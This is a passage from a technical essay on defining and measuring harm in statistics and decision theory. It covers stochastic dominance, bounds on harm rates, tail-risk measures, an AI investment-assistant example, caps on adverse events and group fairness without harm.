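Richens and colleagues' theorem about factual objectives still applies, though. Treatment 2's harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on which patients have the allergy, and the recorded causes of death would be the same whatever the rate. We can learn from those records whom the drug killed, but not who would have lived without it.

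Whether that is a defect depends on what the doctor cares about. The records may be enough for someone who prefers treatment 1 because the doctor does not cause the deaths under it, but not for someone who wants to know how many people would have been better off untreated.

The reply also depends on telling the two kinds of death apart. This is easy when the drug kills in a way that the disease does not, as when a patient's throat swells shut minutes after an injection. It is much harder when the drug makes an ordinary cause of death more common. Suppose an arthritis drug weakens the immune system, and 8 in 1,000 patients who take it die of pneumonia, compared with 5 in 1,000 who do not. Examining the eight bodies may not show which patients would have escaped pneumonia without the drug.

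The investigators could attribute the three extra deaths to the drug without identifying which patients it killed. That number is right if the drug never prevents a death from pneumonia. But gains and losses can also cancel within this single cause of death. If the drug prevents two pneumonia deaths, perhaps because patients in less pain move about more, it must cause five to produce the same excess of three.

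A drug can also kill through the disease itself. If the drug suppresses a response that would have cleared an infection, the patient dies of the infection, and the death certificate may list the infection as the cause. This death would have a value of 0 in the trial, even though the patient would have recovered without the drug.

To put such a death in the right column, someone has to judge what caused it. In the interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid distinguishes this task from predicting what a treatment will do. He says he still needs "some sort of counterfactual construction" to think about the causes of something that has already happened, and that he dislikes this but has no alternative. So when the mechanism is not obvious, an investigator who writes "died of the drug" on a trial form may be relying on the counterfactual reasoning that the interventionist definition was supposed to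 avoid.

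## Harm as a failure of stochastic dominance

Averaging outcomes requires assigning a number to each, and the choice of numbers can decide whether an action counts as harmful. Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, give an example with three ordered outcomes. Under the default, 40% of people have the worst outcome, 20% the middle one and 40% the best. Under the action, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. If the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, the action has the higher average when the middle outcome scores above 0.5, and the default does when it scores below.

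First-order stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing the whole outcome distributions. Let F₁(y) be the share of people whose outcome is y or worse under the action, and F₀(y) the share under the default. The action dominates the default if

F₁(y) ≤ F₀(y) for every threshold y

An action is harmful in this sense if the inequality fails at any outcome. In the example, it holds at the worst outcome, where 20% of people end up under the action and 40% under the default. It fails at the middle outcome, because 80% of people end up there or lower under the action, compared with 60% under the default. The action therefore counts as harmful whatever the middle outcome is worth.

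Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, argue that people who ask whether a new treatment is better usually have dominance in mind, not a higher average. In their example, athletes' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under an old training programme, and mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5 under a new one. The new programme has the higher average, but its weakest quarter of athletes score lower, rank for rank, than the weakest quarter under the old programme.

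### Agreement among all utilities

Dominance holds exactly when the action has at least as good an average for every non-decreasing utility, meaning every utility that never scores a better outcome lower. To see why, take a scale with levels 1 to J and build a person's utility in steps, adding u(j) − u(j − 1) for each level j that the person reaches. The average is then

E[u(Y)] = u(1) + Σ [u(j) − u(j − 1)] × P(Y ≥ j), summing over j = 2, …, J

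Because none of the steps is negative, an action that brings at least as many people up to each level has at least as high an average utility. If dominance fails at some threshold, the action has the lower average under a utility of 1 for everyone above that threshold and 0 for everyone else.

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) cites this equivalence and a second one. Under the second, an action dominates the default when each quantile of its outcome distribution, such as the 10th percentile or the median, is at least as high as the default's.

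With only two outcomes, there is one threshold to check, so one option dominates another exactly when its recovery rate is at least as high. The treatment, with a 49% recovery rate, therefore dominates no treatment, where 21% recover, even though it may prevent a fifth of patients from recovering.

### The coupling theorem

The link between dominance and counterfactual harm is a theorem usually credited to Volker Strassen's work of 1965. An action dominates the default if and only if some joint distribution that fits both outcome distributions leaves nobody worse off. A "coupling" is any such way of pairing up the two sets of outcomes. (*Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) points out that Strassen mentioned the result only briefly, as one application of a different theorem.)

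*An invitation to coupling and copulas* (Colonius, 2015) proves the easier direction. If nobody is worse off under the action, then everyone who ends up at or below a threshold under the action would also have been at or below it under the default. So the share of people at or below the threshold cannot be larger under the action than under the default.

For the other direction, we can rank people from worst to best by their outcome under the default, rank the outcomes that the action produces in the same way, and give each person the outcome at their own rank. Under dominance, every quantile is at least as high under the action as under the default, so nobody is worse off. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) notes that this pairing leaves nobody worse off exactly when dominance holds.

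But the theorem only guarantees that a harmless joint distribution exists, and the real one may differ. In the athletes example, Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues treat each programme as acting on natural talent, so that the more talented athlete always does better. Each athlete then has the same rank under either programme, so comparing results at each rank compares the same person's results. Ciaccio (2025), in *Distributional Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, cites evidence that data often contradict this assumption, and recommends dominance tests because they compare distributions "anonymously", without tracking who occupies which rank.

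### Identical distributions, different harm

Suppose that outcomes 1, 2 and 3, from worst to best, are equally common under both actions. The action might change nothing. It might also move people around in either of these ways:

| Outcome under the default | Outcome under the action, case A | Outcome under the action, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Share worse off** | **One third** | **Two thirds** |

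The outcome distributions are identical in every case, so the action and the default dominate each other whether the action harms nobody, a third of people or two thirds. In case A, a third of people lose two points each, and in case B, two thirds lose one point each, so the expected harm is 2/3 of a point in both.

A longer scale makes this worse. With 100 equally common outcomes, an action could move 99 people in every 100 down by one place and the remaining person from the bottom to the top. A trial would show no difference between the two arms.

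### The smallest harm rate that fits the data

When dominance fails, the size of the failure gives a lower limit on the harm rate. Pick any threshold y. The people at or below it under the action divide into those who would also have been at or below it under the default, and those who would have been above it:

F₁(y) = P(Y(1) ≤ y and Y(0) ≤ y) + P(Y(1) ≤ y < Y(0))

The first term cannot exceed F₀(y). Everyone in the second term is worse off, so it cannot exceed the harm rate. It follows that the harm rate is at least F₁(y) − F₀(y). This is true at every threshold, so the largest difference gives the tightest limit:

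P(harm) ≥ the largest value of F₁(y) − F₀(y), or zero if no value is positive

In Lu and colleagues' example, the largest difference is 80% − 60% = 20%. The harm rate can be that low. If 20% of people rise from the worst outcome to the middle, 20% fall from the best to the middle, and everyone else stays where they were, the distributions match those in the example and exactly 20% of people are harmed.

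The bound comes from a question Andrey Kolmogorov posed about the sum of two random quantities when only their separate distributions are known. Makarov and Rüschendorf answered it independently in 1982, according to Zhang and Richardson's *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024). Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park later applied the answer to treatment effects in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (2009).

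Rank-by-rank pairing minimises the average loss, but it does not always minimise the harm rate. For the two training programmes, it leaves 25% of athletes worse off, although the largest difference between the two curves is only about 4%. Another joint distribution can reach that 4% by concentrating large losses on a few athletes.

The harm rate also has an upper limit. Anyone who would have had outcome y or worse under the default, and has y or better under the action, is not worse off. These people make up at least F₀(y) − P(Y(1) < y) of the population, so the harm rate is at most 1 minus the largest value of this difference over all y. On a continuous scale with identical distributions, the upper limit is 100%. Zhang and Richardson distinguish limits that a joint distribution can reach from limits that it can only approach, and this one is of the second kind. The data are consistent with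 a harm rate of 99.9% but not 100%, because if everyone were worse off, the distribution would have to shift downwards.

### A stroke trial

In *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, Mandel and Rodan (2026) apply both limits to a trial of 500 stroke patients. One group received usual care plus a treatment delivered through the blocked artery, and the other received usual care alone. Ninety days later, doctors graded each patient on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from no symptoms to death. Researchers have assigned widely varying utilities to these grades, so a comparison that needs no utilities is attractive.

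| Outcome after 90 days | With the treatment | Usual care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| Severe disability or worse | 26.6% | 34.1% |
| Moderately severe disability or worse | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Moderate disability or worse | 67.4% | 80.9% |
| Slight disability or worse | 88.4% | 94.0% |

The treatment does better at every threshold, so it dominates usual care and the smallest possible harm rate is zero. The largest is 62.2%. With usual care, 64.4% of patients would have moderately severe disability or worse, and with the treatment 26.6% do worse than that grade. At least 64.4% − 26.6% = 37.8% of patients are therefore no worse off, but the other 62.2% might be worse off. Between 15.5% and 79% benefit.

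Such wide ranges are common. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses Fan and Park's bounds and finds that between 28% and 96% of borrowers have a positive individual effect.

If the two potential outcomes were independent, the treatment would harm 33% of the stroke patients. When outcomes take only two values and the potential outcomes are positively correlated, the harm rate calculated by assuming independence is an upper limit. Mandel and Rodan show that this limit no longer holds with three or more levels. In a limiting case of one of their examples, a quarter of people score 2 and three quarters score 3 under the default, while half score 1 and half score 2 under the action. If the two scores were independent, the action would harm 87.5% of people. But if everyone who would have scored 2 drops to 1, and those who would have scored 3 drop to either 1 or 2, the action harms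 everybody, even though people who do better under the default still tend to do better under the action.

Mandel and Rodan therefore propose assuming instead that patients who would reach a given grade with usual care are at least as likely as patients in general to reach that grade or better with the treatment. They doubt that this is true of the worse grades. Assuming it only for moderate disability and better lowers the maximum harm rate from 62.2% to 48.8%, which is still high.

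### Why the errors run one way

If first-order dominance fails, F₁(y) exceeds F₀(y) at some threshold, and the lower limit on the harm rate is above zero. Someone is then worse off under every joint distribution that fits the data. If dominance holds, harm may be absent, but the data cannot show that it is. The measure can therefore miss harm, but it never reports harm where there is none. (This supposes that each person has a definite outcome under each action, which is doubtful where chance decides, as in Russian roulette.)

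The same holds for any measure that respects dominance, meaning that it never scores a dominating action below the default. If such a measure scores an action below the default, the action does not dominate the default and so must leave someone worse off. The average of any non-decreasing utility respects dominance, as do the median and the share of people above a poverty line. Interventionist harm within a group of similar patients therefore implies counterfactual harm to some of them, as among the non-carriers in the genetic-marker example.

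Measures that don't respect dominance can indicate harm where there is none. Suppose everyone scores 5 under the default, and the action leaves half of them at 5 and raises the other half to 10. Nobody is worse off, but subtracting the variance from the average gives the action a score of 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25, well below the default's 5. Ciaccio suggests Gini coefficients as another way to compare distributions. Here the coefficient would rise from zero, correctly showing more inequality, but it would be a mistake to treat that rise as harm.

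### Second-order dominance

A weaker condition considers only people who dislike risk. An action second-order dominates the default if its average is at least as high for every utility that is non-decreasing and concave, which means that each extra unit of outcome adds no more utility than the one before. Equivalently, for every threshold y,

E[max(0, y − Y(1))] ≤ E[max(0, y − Y(0))]

The expression on each side is the average shortfall below y, counting people above y as having no shortfall.

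Suppose the action gives everyone 5, while under the default half the people get 0 and half get 10. At a threshold of 8, the action's average shortfall is 3. Under the default, half the people fall short by 8 and the rest by nothing, for an average of 4. The action does at least as well at every other threshold too, so it second-order dominates the default. Yet the half who would have had 10 under the default each lose 5.

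First-order dominance does detect this harm. Everyone has an outcome of 5 or less under the action, but only half of people do under the default, so the harm rate is at least 50%. Because the action's outcome is certain, the rate is exactly 50%. An action can therefore pass the second-order test even when the data prove that it harms half the population.

Second-order dominance can hold even when an action harms people, because it lets some people's gains offset others' losses. Its version of the coupling theorem requires only a joint distribution in which people who share an outcome under the action would have averaged no more than that outcome under the default. Suppose the action gives everyone 5, whereas under the default half would have had 10 and half 0. The condition is met, because the default average is also 5. A risk-averse person who didn't know which half they were in would prefer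 the action, but that doesn't compensate the people who would have had 10. An action that fails second-order dominance, however, also fails first-order dominance and so must harm someone.

### Separate groups and separate outcomes

Combining groups can hide a failure of first-order dominance. Lu and colleagues combine their earlier population, here called group A, with a group B of equal size.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
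|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, default | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Group A, action | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B, default | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, action | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone, default | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone, action | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The action dominates the default across the whole population, but it harms at least 20% of group A, and therefore at least 10% of everyone.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus 2022) gives a general rule for any numerical outcome. It takes the largest excess of F₁ over F₀ within each group, or zero if there is none, and averages these figures across the population. The result is the smallest harm rate that fits the data once the groups are known. Finer groups can raise this minimum but never lower it, because an action that dominates in every group also dominates overall. As doctors measure more features, the verdict on the whole population can therefore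 change from "possibly harmless" to "harmful" but not back, whereas the interventionist verdict on Anna switched back and forth. The verdict on Anna's own group could still switch under dominance. Even dominance in every group does not rule out harm, since the rotation could happen inside each one.

People can also have several outcomes at once, and then checking each one separately is not enough. Suppose that, under the default, half of patients can walk and are free of pain, while the other half can't walk and are in pain. Under the action, half can only walk and half are only free of pain. Each benefit reaches 50% of patients either way, but nobody has both under the action, so everyone who would have had both loses one. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) states a version of the coupling theorem that covers such cases. It requires a comparison for every set of outcomes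 that, if it contains an outcome, also contains every outcome at least as good. "Can walk and is free of pain" is such a set, and the share of patients in it falls from 50% to zero.

### Testing for dominance

Real trials have limited numbers of patients, so investigators have to allow for chance. Many tests start from the hypothesis that dominance holds and look for evidence against it. Rejecting dominance is evidence that the action harms someone. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues warn against treating a failure to reject it as proof of dominance, since the trial may have been too small.

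To gather evidence for dominance, investigators would have to reject the hypothesis that it fails. Berger showed in 1988 that no useful test can do this in general. An action could improve almost everyone's outcome but leave one person in a million worse off than anyone under the default. Dominance would then fail, but a trial of ordinary size would almost never detect the failure. For a given false-positive rate, no test does better than ignoring the data and declaring dominance at random at that rate.

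The problem is less severe on a scale with few levels, where investigators can test each threshold. But in the stroke trial, deaths differ by only 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the treatment increases deaths, in which case the treatment would fail dominance.

Estimates of the lower limit, by contrast, tend to be too high. Even if an action dominates, random variation can push the action's share above the default's at some threshold, and picking the largest excess then exaggerates the harm. Lu and colleagues simulate trials of 100 people and find that a closely related bound is 2 to 4 percentage points too high on average. A correction based on resampling the data reduces the error to about 1 point or less.

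Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues propose testing a relaxed version of dominance instead. One option is to test whether the share of ranks at which the action does worse, which is 25% for the new training programme, is below some small threshold. Another is to test how much of each distribution must be discarded before dominance holds. Investigators can find evidence for these weaker claims. But even a small failure of dominance means that the action must have harmed someone, so an action that certainly did harm can pass the relaxed tests, though it could not satisfy strict dominance.

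### Decision rules that respect dominance

Manski and Tetenov use stochastic dominance to judge rules for making decisions from data, such as which treatment to choose after a trial. Because trial results vary by chance, each rule has a distribution of losses across possible results. Abraham Wald's classical theory compares the averages of these distributions. Manski and Tetenov instead discard a rule if some alternative's loss distribution is at least as low, in the sense of dominance, in every situation the planner considers possible, and strictly lower in at least one.

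The two approaches agree when a planner must choose one of two treatments for everyone, because only two losses are possible in each situation. They can disagree in other problems. The James–Stein estimator, a method for estimating several unknown averages at once, has a lower average loss than the obvious method whatever the true values are. But when Manski and Tetenov simulated it with three true averages of zero, losses above about 12 were more common with James–Stein, so it doesn't stochastically dominate the obvious method.

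These distributions describe possible samples rather than people, and Manski and Tetenov do not define harm. Their principle rules out an option when another dominates it. Treating every failure of dominance as harm is far more restrictive, since it rules out any option that does not dominate the default. In group A, neither option dominates the other, so their principle would permit both. But a planner who refuses to cause harm would keep whichever option was already in use, because switching either way makes at least 20% of people worse off.

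Harm-averse doctors can violate even the weaker principle. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 saves 81% of patients instead of 80%, but still kills 10% who would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 saves 80% and harms nobody, so the improved treatment dominates it on survival. With harm-penalised utility, the improved treatment has an expected utility of 0.81 − 0.1λ, so a doctor with λ above 0.1 chooses treatment 1 and accepts one more death per 100 patients. Manski and Tetenov think it evident that choices should respect dominance, and by that standard the doctor is making a mistake. A harm-averse doctor would deny that only survival rates matter.

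## Harm as a worse tail of outcomes

An action fails stochastic dominance if it leaves too many people below some threshold, even one that only the best-off would otherwise pass. People who worry about harm often care mainly about the people who end up worst off, such as patients left severely disabled or savers who lose everything. On this view, an action is harmful if it makes the worst outcomes worse.

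### Variance, quantiles and CVaR

Portfolio theory usually handles bad outcomes by subtracting a penalty for variance from the average return. This penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. A low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, avoids that problem but describes only one point in the distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the whole lower tail. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, define it as

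CVaR at level α = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 0 to α

where Q(u) is the u-quantile of the outcomes. In words, it is the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α.

Suppose five equal groups of patients score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 under the default and 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 under the action. The CVaR at 40% is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 under the default and 30 under the action. At 30%, the tail includes the lowest group and half of the next, so the default's CVaR is (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30)/0.3, or about 16.7. If the lowest group's default score fell from 10 to 0, the 40% quantile would still be 30, but the CVaR at 40% would fall to 15.

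A randomised trial identifies all these quantities, because each depends on one outcome distribution at a time. Fang and colleagues estimate the distribution for patients with given features, then calculate whichever measure the doctor prefers. They apply the method to ACTG175, a trial of antiretroviral drugs in adults with HIV.

Like the median, CVaR respects first-order dominance, so an action that lowers it at any level must leave someone worse off. But losses above the tail have no effect on CVaR. Suppose an action leaves the three lowest groups at 10, 30 and 50 and cuts the other two to 60. The CVaR at 40% is still 20, although the outcome distributions imply that at least 40% of patients are worse off.

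In practice, tail measures favour people who are badly off. In data on college attendance, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that risk-averse objectives shift treatment towards people with lower welfare, even without explicit weights for equality. *Optimal Policy Learning for Multi-Action Treatment with Risk Preference using Stata* (2025) finds that a risk-averse policy narrows the spread of outcomes but lowers their average. Giving priority to the badly off is a reasonable aim, but it differs from not making anyone worse off.

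Developers also use these measures when they train language models to produce responses that score well. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that maximises the average score of the worst fraction of responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that limiting a model's average safety cost guarantees nothing about the tail, and instead requires the model's costs to compare favourably with a reference model's under first-order dominance. Developers can observe the whole tail because they can score every response.

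### The worst-off and the worst-affected

The worst-off people under an action need not be the people it affects worst. The five groups' scores could arise in either of these ways:

| Score under the default | Score under the action, case A | Effect, case A | Score under the action, case B | Effect, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | +10 | 40 | +30 |
| 30 | 40 | +10 | 50 | +20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 70 | +20 |
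| 70 | 70 | 0 | 90 | +20 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 | −70 |

In both cases, the action raises the CVaR of outcomes at 40% from 20 to 30. But the average effect on the worst-affected 40% is zero in case A and (−70 + 20)/2 = −25 in case B.

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proposes this second quantity, the CVaR of individual effects, as a measure of an action's risk. A trial does not identify it. Suppose outcomes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the action raises the mean from 0 to 0.5. The average for the worst-off tenth then rises from −1.75 to −1.25. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth depends on ρ, the correlation between the two potential outcomes:

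0.5 − 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ)

This is +0.5 if the correlation is 1, about −0.3 if it is 0.9, and about −2 if it is zero. The action dominates the default in every case.

Kallus cites the economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who defend the outcome measure by arguing that a policymaker's preferences over the two outcome distributions should decide the matter. Kallus answers that this treats the policymaker as someone choosing between lotteries, when the concern should be for the individuals affected. A person in case B who drops from 90 to 20 is not helped by someone else leaving the bottom group.

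Another option is to measure how the action affects the people who would be worst off without it. In case B, the lowest 40% under the default gain 25 points on average. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) uses the outcome distributions to derive limits on this kind of effect. It finds that microfinance significantly helped the poor even though the overall average effect was not significant. That finding is compatible with large losses among people higher in the default distribution.

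### What average effects reveal about the worst-affected

The CVaR of individual effects at 25% is the lowest average effect in any group that makes up a quarter of the population. With trial data, researchers can only search among groups defined by measured features, and the lowest average among those groups cannot be below the lowest overall. Kallus uses this to show that the CVaR of individual effects is never higher than the CVaR of the conditional average effects.

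In Anna's trial, where the drug's average effect was +4, the upper limit for the worst-affected quarter is also +4 if doctors measure nothing. If they measure the marker, the limit falls to −12, the average effect among non-carriers. If they measure both the marker and age, it falls to −30, because older non-carriers are a quarter of all patients and lose 30 points on average. Measuring more features can lower this limit but never raise it.

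Kallus applies the limit to a French trial of job counselling and considers a hypothetical switch from a privately run programme to a public one. The switch would raise the share of people who find work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. Yet at 90% confidence, the average effect was negative in a group containing 56% of participants. Kallus found no significant risk when using only age, school dropout, African national origin and residence in the Paris region.

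The switch must leave more than half of the 56% no worse off, so that figure is not a harm rate. The gain of 1.22 points was a 4.9% increase, so about 25% of people found work under the private programme, and only they could lose a job through the switch. A tail average can also be negative when a few people lose heavily and everyone else in the tail gains a little.

Kallus also needs a lower limit on the CVaR to show how badly the worst-affected might fare. If nobody's effect is more than b below the average for people with the same features, the true CVaR is at most b below the upper limit. Kallus derives another lower limit from the spread of outcomes in each arm. It doesn't require that assumption, but it leaves a wider range of possible values.

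With two-valued outcomes, the harm rate h and the average effect d determine the CVaR of individual effects:

CVaR at level α = max(−1, −h/α, 1 − (1 − d)/α)

Each person's effect is −1, 0 or +1. The first term applies when the treatment harms everyone in the tail, the second when the tail also includes people it doesn't affect, and the third when the tail extends to people it helps. (Kallus's *What's the Harm?* prints d − 1 instead of 1 − d in the last term. At α = 1, that would give 2 − d, when the answer has to be d.)

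This measure differs between the two drugs with 80% survival. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is 0 with treatment 1 and −1 with treatment 2, assuming the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided. The CVaR of outcomes depends only on the survival rate, so it is the same for both drugs at every level. In the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth could be anything from −1 to 0.

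### Quantiles of individual effects

*Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) uses a quantile of the individual effects instead of a tail average. Cui and Han worry about treatments that help a few people a lot and make most people slightly worse off. If 10% of a group gain 20 points and 90% lose 1, the average effect is +1.1 but the median effect is −1, so a policymaker who goes by the median would not treat the group. Cui and Han compare this to a majority vote in which people vote for the treatment if they would gain from it.

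A more prudent policymaker could require the 25th percentile of the effects to be at least zero, so that no more than a quarter of the group may lose. But the rule does not depend on how much they lose. If 20% of a group lose 100 points each and 80% gain 1, the 25th percentile is +1, so the policymaker treats a group whose average effect is −19.2. A CVaR of individual effects would reflect those losses.

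Cui and Han use percentiles of the effects rather than compare the 25th percentiles of the two outcome distributions, because different people may occupy that rank under each action. They tested both approaches on data from 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. The rule based on the 75th percentile of the effects recommended the procedure more often than the one based on the 25th, as one would expect from a less prudent rule. Differences between outcome quantiles showed no clear pattern.

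The quantile of effects is not identified either. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) discusses the tightest limits that the two outcome distributions allow. When zero lies between these limits, Cui and Han choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret, so they treat if the upper limit is further from zero than the lower one.

Such decisions can depend heavily on assumptions. In data on job training, one worker's limits on the 25th percentile were −8.07 and 0.40, which favours withholding training. When Cui and Han assumed that people who would earn more without training also tend to earn more with it, the limits became −0.37 and 0.45, which favours training. For another worker, the same assumption changed the decision from training to no training. For a third, the ranges estimated with and without the assumption did not overlap, although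 a correct assumption can only narrow the range. The estimates for individual workers are therefore probably unreliable.

### An assistant that manages Alice's investment

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to argue that penalising risk differs from avoiding harm. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects a normally distributed return, Y, whose mean and standard deviation are both $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as K = 1.

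An assistant that maximises the average return chooses K = 20. Alice can then expect $2,000, but if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. Now suppose the assistant subtracts r times the variance, where r is its risk aversion. The options score as follows:

- **Multiply by K:** 100K − 10,000rK²
- **Add $10:** 110 − 10,000r
- **Cancel:** 80

Setting the derivative of the first score to zero gives K = 1/(200r), and the score at that K is 1/(4r). (If r is below 0.00025, this K is above the limit of 20, so the assistant uses 20.) Cancelling is better than the best K when 1/(4r) is below 80, that is, when r exceeds 1/320, or 0.003125.

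| Risk aversion r | Best K | Score with best K | Score with the extra $10 | Score if cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 250 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.002 | 2.5 | 125 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.003 | 1.67 | 83.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.004 | 1.25 | 62.5 | 70 | 80 |

The assistant never takes the extra $10. That option beats the best K only when r is between about 0.0032 and 0.0078, but cancelling beats the extra $10 whenever r is above 0.003. (Richens and colleagues' main text gives 0.0032 as the point where the assistant cancels. They also say that it may reduce the investment, but with these numbers K is still 1.6 when it switches to cancelling.)

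Cancelling has a 58% chance of leaving Alice worse off, because the market would have returned more than $80, and the expected harm is about $51. The assistant prefers cancelling because it removes the market risk, which Alice had accepted before the assistant acted. The problem arises partly because the assistant is more cautious than Alice, who would not have invested if her r were above 0.002. But an assistant with r below 0.002 would multiply her stake by more than 2.5, so it would pass up the certain gain too.

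Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does no better when applied to outcomes. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes is the mean minus 1.75 standard deviations.

| Option | Average return | Worst tenth of returns | Worst tenth of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $100 | −$75 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | −$1,510 | −$1,434 |
| Add $10 | $110 | −$65 | +$10 |
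| Cancel | $80 | $80 | −$195 |

An assistant that maximises the CVaR of returns at 10%, or at any level below about 40%, cancels the investment. Above that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so it never adds the $10 either. Maximising a low quantile instead leads to the same two choices.

The last column shows each option's effect on Alice compared with leaving the investment alone. Maximising this CVaR leads the assistant to take the extra $10, as it should. The assistant can calculate these effects because its choice doesn't affect the market, so one value of Y determines Alice's return under every option. A doctor has no single value that determines a patient's outcomes both with and without a drug.

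An assistant that maximises harm-penalised utility also chooses the extra $10, but only when λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which gives Alice about a one-in-six chance of losing 20 times as much as she otherwise would have. Richens and colleagues are right that this assistant never lowers her expected return, but many investors would still prefer the one that cancels.

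A variance penalty can reduce harm by coincidence. In Richens and colleagues' model of an antipsychotic drug, outcomes vary more at higher doses, so the penalty favours lower doses, which also do less harm. If a drug made patients' outcomes more alike, the penalty would favour higher doses, even if those doses made some patients worse off.

### Caps on adverse events

A fixed limit on bad outcomes can also blame an action for risks it did not create. If Alice's assistant had to keep the average of the worst tenth of returns above zero, it could not add the $10, even though leaving the investment alone would break the rule by more. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, avoid this by measuring risk against a baseline. They look for the treatment policy with the best average outcome, subject to a cap on a separate adverse event:

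P(adverse event under the policy) − P(adverse event without treatment) ≤ cap

The arthritis drug raises deaths from pneumonia from 5 to 8 per 1,000 patients, and only the 3 added deaths count against it. If the cap is 2 extra deaths per 1,000 and the added risk is the same for everyone, the policy can treat at most two-thirds of patients. If the risk varies, the policy should give priority to patients who benefit most per unit of added risk.

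*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to control treatment risk using trial data or records of ordinary care, even when doctors' choices have biased those records. Most earlier methods for controlling adverse events require randomised data. The paper distinguishes controlling treatment risk from limiting the harm rate.

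The cap limits only the net number of extra events. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues assume that treatment raises the risk in every group of patients with the same features, but treatment could prevent the event for some patients in a group. If the arthritis drug causes five pneumonia deaths per 1,000 patients treated and prevents two, treating two-thirds of patients meets the cap of 2 extra deaths per 1,000 but causes about 3.3 deaths per 1,000.

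## Harm as a loss to a group

A cap on extra adverse events across a whole population allows all of them to fall on one group. Suppose a hospital replaces the software that selects patients for cancer tests, and the new software finds more cancers overall but fewer in women. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study how automated decisions affect groups such as women or ethnic minorities, often count this as harm. On this view, a new system does no harm if no group does worse on average than under a reference system.

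### The no-harm constraint

Let G be a person's group, U₁ the person's utility under the new system and U₀ the utility under the reference system. The constraint is

E[U₁ | G = g] ≥ E[U₀ | G = g] for every group g

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. This constraint is a Pareto constraint applied to groups instead of individuals. A violation differs from interventionist harm only in comparing people who share a group rather than people who share every relevant feature.

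Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, apply the constraint to image classifiers. A group loses if the new model makes more errors on it than a baseline model trained to minimise overall errors. The result therefore depends on how well the baseline was trained, since a poorly trained one is easy to outperform in every group. Tan and colleagues train many baselines and use the one whose group accuracies come closest to the best that any baseline reached for each group.

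### Separate classifiers for separate groups

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, start from the problem that one model can serve a majority at a minority's expense. In their example, the features that predict a positive result in group A predict a negative one in group B. Training a separate model for each group misclassifies 33% of people in both. A single model trained on everyone follows the pattern in group A, which is slightly larger, so it misclassifies 33% of group A and 67% of group B. If the single model is required to be equally accurate for both groups, it misclassifies 50% of each.

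Ustun and colleagues would use a separate model for each group only if the models satisfy two guarantees. R_g(h) is the error rate of model h on group g, h_g is group g's own model, and h₀ is the single model trained on everyone.

- **Rationality:** R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g. The reference is the single model.
- **Envy-freeness:** R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k) for every pair of groups g and k. The reference is the model that another group receives.

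In both cases, a loss is a higher error rate on people outside the training data. But envy-freeness can fail even if no one is worse off than before. If a group's own model cuts its error rate from 20% to 15%, but another group's model would have cut it to 12%, envy-freeness fails even if the change hurt none of the group's members.

Separate models can also do worse than a single one when a group supplies too little data. The method therefore splits the population by one attribute at a time, then uses held-back data to discard any set of models that significantly violates a guarantee. On test data from five datasets covering income, criminal reoffending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the final models did not significantly violate any guarantee. However, the significance test treats a guarantee as met unless the data show otherwise, so a loss to a small group could go undetected.

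### Levelling down and minimum standards

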